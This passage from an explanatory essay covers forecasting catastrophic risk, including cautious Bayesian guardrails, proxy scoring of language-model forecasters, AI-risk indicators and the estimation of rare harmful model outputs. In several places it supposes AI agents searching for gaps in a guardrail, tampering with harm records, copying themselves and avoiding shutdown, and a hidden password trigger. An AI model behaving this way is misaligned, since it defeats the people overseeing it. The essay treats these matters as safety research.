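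The method ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the kept theories. For the battery warehouse, with α at 0.1 or less, the cautious bound is 30% under either prior, because the theory that the batteries make the sprinklers ineffective has at least a tenth of the weight.

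The method guarantees that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory has at least a 1 − δ probability of never dropping out, even if conditions change over time. The bound then holds for every action at once, so an agent can't find an exception by searching for one. This guarantee is much stronger than that of epistemic caution, which limits only the share of failures.

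The true theory must be on the list, though, and someone has to guess its prior weight to set α. If no theory on the list includes the possibility that sprinklers fail, the bound stays at 1%. The list should also include separate theories for harm itself and for recorded harm. Like the two reporters, these theories agree until the recording fails, and the method is likely to keep both until then. If the true theory treats tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper.

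A more cautious guardrail raises more false alarms. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005, so a theory with 0.05% of the total weight may be enough to block an action. This is close to what Tetlock and colleagues warned about, where anyone who can imagine a catastrophe has a veto. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also list overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent.

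They measured the trade-off in a simulated game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chose one of ten actions and learned from the rewards how profitable each action was. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so profit and safety conflicted. They ran 10,000 games for each setting.

With α near 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. Settings in between did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary average over theories, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. At a threshold of 10%, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of ending in an explosion.

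Dilution appeared again in a separate test. With large values of α, the bound was at or above the real risk much more often than the theory guaranteed. But for actions with a real risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low. The overall figure was good because of the less dangerous actions.

The game had at most 1,024 theories to weigh. A guardrail for open-ended actions would need a neural network to estimate the weights. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect finding the set of plausible theories to be much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The guarantee would not cover the network's errors, which an agent could search for.

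## What can be checked when the outcome will not arrive in time?

A guardrail has to assess an action before its outcome is known, and the outcomes that matter most may take decades or leave nobody to record them. Backtesting on past events avoids the wait, but Paleka and colleagues found that answers leak into such tests, and backtesting can't cover kinds of catastrophe that have never happened. Consistency checks are one substitute for the missing outcome, and questions that resolve in 2028 will test how well they work. Researchers have also proposed several others.

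### Can forecasters score one another?

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward forecasts on questions that never resolve. They divide people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. Someone who expects the other team to look for the truth can best predict its median by looking for the truth too.

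People can also agree without doing any work. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all build careful models and say 500 million, but they could all say zero instead, and then nobody would gain by giving a different answer. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who always does the work removes this lazy solution, provided the others know that such a person is taking part and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number.

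A forecaster who has read information the other team hasn't seen also has no reason to use it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

In a test of the method in early June 2021, 1,284 people were asked to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including share prices, Covid cases and the temperature in Sydney. One randomly chosen group could win prizes for the best Brier scores, a second for forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery, regardless of accuracy. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

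| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize for Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the first measure, rewarding people for matching the panel of superforecasters worked as well as rewarding accuracy, and on the second it worked slightly less well. The people rewarded for matching seem simply to have given their own best guesses. Their median forecast for new Covid cases in India was about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000, while the superforecasters said 75,000.

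The experiment shows that the reward produces honest effort, but not that the panel will be right about a question nobody can check. In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies similarly (the rank correlation was 0.83), but later research gave only weak support to their favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order. It did support some of the ranking, such as the low place for banning gatherings of more than 50 people.

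The forecasters also predicted total deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had already recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring does not penalise a mistake that both teams make.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios and for judging ways to reduce the risk of human extinction. It could make people think harder about such questions, but the superforecasters' record on temperatures and share prices gives little reason to use their median as the standard of truth about extinction.

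### Proxy scoring for language models

Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to AI. They score each model's forecast immediately against an *extremised* average of other models' forecasts, taken on the log-odds scale. Extremising, as defined in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), means moving a probability closer to 0 if it is below 50% and closer to 1 if it is above.

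The reason for doing this is that averaged forecasts tend to be underconfident. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each has a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 80%. Together the two pieces justify 94%, but the average is still 80%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) proves that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident in nearly all cases.

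Hege and Kutyniok report that proxy scores correlate strongly with the Brier scores models receive once questions resolve. Proxy scores also predict future performance almost as well as Brier scores and fluctuate much less over time. The method of combining forecasts matters a great deal, since simple means and medians sometimes did poorly.

Checking forecasters without waiting for outcomes could save a lot of time. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a member of the original Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones. The project needed nine months to build a record that long.

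Extremising is risky for rare events. Suppose a kind of disaster normally has a 1% chance, and two models have separate evidence that each raises it to 10%. Together, the evidence justifies 55%. But extremising moves the 10% average down because it is below one half, and doubling its log-odds gives 1.2%. A model that made no use of the evidence and forecast 1% would then get a better proxy score than one that correctly forecast 55%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* warns that simply moving the average towards 0 or 1 is sure to help only when the event happens half the time overall.

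Even a perfect way of combining forecasts can't reveal an error that all the models share. For example, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. If the combined forecast was 5%, a model that said 30% would have had a squared error of 0.06 against it, while a model that said 5% would have had none. Once OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, their Brier scores would have been 0.49 and 0.90, respectively.

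Models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text. The strong correlation between proxy scores and Brier scores comes from questions that have resolved, and we don't know whether it holds for questions that all the models get wrong together. Using proxy scores as a training reward could also make agreement between models weaker evidence of accuracy, since it would teach them to agree with one another.

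### Which early events would tell rival views apart?

Forecasters who disagree about a distant risk may also disagree about the chance of an earlier event. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to two views of AI. One puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%, so the observer's own forecast is about 10%. The first view also puts the chance of a particular event by 2030 at 40%, while the second puts it at 10%.

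If the event happens, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the first view from 50% to 80%, because that view gave the event a probability of 0.4 and the other gave it 0.1. The observer's forecast of catastrophe rises to 16%. If the event doesn't happen, the weight falls to 40% and the forecast to 8%. This assumes that neither view changes its own forecast of catastrophe. If both views had given the event 40%, the weights would stay the same whether or not it happened, just as more fires in ordinary warehouses can't help distinguish between the two hypotheses about batteries.

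An early event can also change one person's forecast. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are coherent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. By the log score, learning whether the event happened would on average bring this person only about 5% of the way to knowing whether there will be a catastrophe. An event that would change their mind completely but has almost no chance of happening would be even less informative on average.

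In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to look for good early indicators of the risk. After eight weeks, the worried group's median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was still 0.12%. One of the best indicators was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The typical pair of opponents expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

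Much of the disagreement was about things that may not be visible by 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

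More informative questions may help. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative some of these were about human extinction. By their judgments, the questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

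Even so, the best of these questions, whether AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, provided only 3.55% as much information as knowing the answer would. The clearest warnings may be disasters themselves, since the most informative question of all, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and society would fail to respond effectively.

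These values also depend on the forecasters' own numbers. When an indicator resolves, it tests the forecast of the indicator but not the forecasts that connect it to catastrophe. In the example above, researchers might learn in 2030 that the reassuring event didn't happen, but not whether 29.7% is the right risk given that it didn't. They can at least check whether forecasters change their forecasts as much as they said they would, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing when the questions resolve.

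### What can a replayable world show?

Forecasts about a simulated world can be checked without waiting for real events. To test causal forecasts, Lee and colleagues save a game of FreeCiv at turn 60, copy it, and change one thing in the copy, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They then let the altered game continue and compare the result with the forecasts.

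Playing a game on once gives only one noisy outcome, as in real life, but replaying it many times can measure the effect of a decision. For example, suppose a treasury passes a certain level in 620 of 1,000 replays with a change to a republic and in 480 of 1,000 without it. The change raises the probability by about 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about two points. A forecaster who predicted a rise of 40 points was wrong, regardless of how any single game turned out.

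In the first experiments, which Lee and colleagues call demonstrations, all nine models improved at least slightly when told about the change. In their later test, models did not improve on average when told a true fact about a game's future, so models may handle some kinds of conditions better than others.

#### Does skill in the game carry over?

Across 30 models, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about FreeCiv had a rank correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on ForecastBench's real-world questions, and a slightly higher one, 0.48, with a general index of AI capability. Accuracy on the FreeCiv questions might therefore measure little more than general capability. The game also has fixed rules and programmed opponents, and Lee and colleagues caution that skill in it may not transfer to worlds with human adversaries who adapt.

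Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts might be similar in the game and the real world, even if the real world is harder to forecast. This would make the game useful, but the size of the gap seems to depend on the subject, since models made better use of information about vaccines than of facts about a FreeCiv game.

Specific weaknesses have transferred between settings better than overall scores have. Merrill and colleagues noticed in FreeCiv that more capable models extrapolated rapid growth too far when it was about to end. They then found the same pattern in the measles and inflation data, in Covid cases from 60 countries, and in house prices from 19 American cities just before the crash of the 2000s.

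They had also said in advance that the problem should occur only when growth speeds up and might then break. It did not appear for influenza, whose outbreaks peaked less sharply than the worst measles epidemics. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between overall scores, because the explanation came from the game and could have failed on real data.

Replaying a simulation many times gives the true probabilities only within that simulation. If an epidemic model leaves out mutation, a million replays will never contain a new variant, and a predictor that also ignores mutation will look perfectly calibrated.

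### Can frequent behaviour predict rare behaviour?

A language model that passes a thousand safety tests may still do something dangerous when people send it a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before any of them happens. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. They can estimate it by sending the request many times, or calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

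They then rank the test requests by this probability and look at how quickly it rises towards the top of the ranking. For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 requests have a probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros in the probability has halved from eight to four. If it keeps halving at each tenfold step, the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 requests will have a probability of at least 1 in 100, and the most dangerous 1 in 100,000 will have at least 1 in 10.

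| Most dangerous share of requests | Chance of a harmful answer is at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | tested |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | tested |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | extrapolated |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 3 | extrapolated |

A tester who sent 1,000 such requests once each would probably see no harmful answer, but a deployment with 100,000 requests would probably include a request that gets a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

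Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. They draw a straight line through the ten highest scores and extend it. A straight line is right if the scores have a *Gumbel* tail, one of three shapes that extreme values approach under fairly general conditions.

One test of this method used Claude models from 2024 and requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The straight-line method used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error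 of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

Jones and colleagues also tested how 100,000 sets of instructions affected a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no tested instructions had made the bad choice more likely than not. A model's choices on such questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

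Unlike forecasting a disaster in the world, this method lets testers repeat a request thousands of times and compare the prediction with a larger test. But they have checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and extending it to billions of requests assumes that the same trend continues well beyond that range.

The line can also bend beyond the tested range. If one request in ten million contains a password that unlocks harmful behaviour, the ten worst requests out of 1,000 will not reveal it. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in deployment come from the same mix as those in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise draws test requests from a given mix to forecast the risk from unseen ones. If one request in 10,000 exceeds some level of risk, then 10,000 requests drawn from that mix have a 63% chance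 of including at least one, but an attacker who chooses requests deliberately may find one with far fewer.

### How much should a tiny probability allow for error?

Sometimes the only evidence that a risk is small is an argument. Suppose a careful analysis concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. That number assumes the analysis is sound, but its theory, its model or its arithmetic may be wrong. The full probability is

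P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

An analysis might put a risk at one in a billion but have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million, making the total about a thousand times what the analysis concluded. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

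*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist had spoken of probabilities of disaster below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The paper suggests allowing for a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong, partly because about one in ten articles in two leading journals contained flawed statistics.

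This gives a ceiling on the risk, which could be much lower. Many statistical mistakes leave an article's conclusion intact, and a safe experiment is still safe if someone defends it with a bad argument. With a 1-in-100 chance of a flaw and a one-in-a-million risk given a flaw, the total would be one in 100 million. The risk given a flaw is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it has to come from whatever people know apart from the argument.

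A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Unlike the probability of the disaster, the rate of flaws can be partly checked against outcomes, by counting how many similar past arguments turned out to be wrong. By the rule of three, however, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 arguments, none of them flawed, and the count would still miss flaws that nobody has found.

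The same allowance could correct a guardrail's estimates, but an allowance based on the average error rate isn't enough when an agent is searching for errors. In the example with a million actions, allowing for the predictor's 100 errors would add only about 0.005 percentage points to each estimate, and the guardrail would still approve all 100 dangerous actions.
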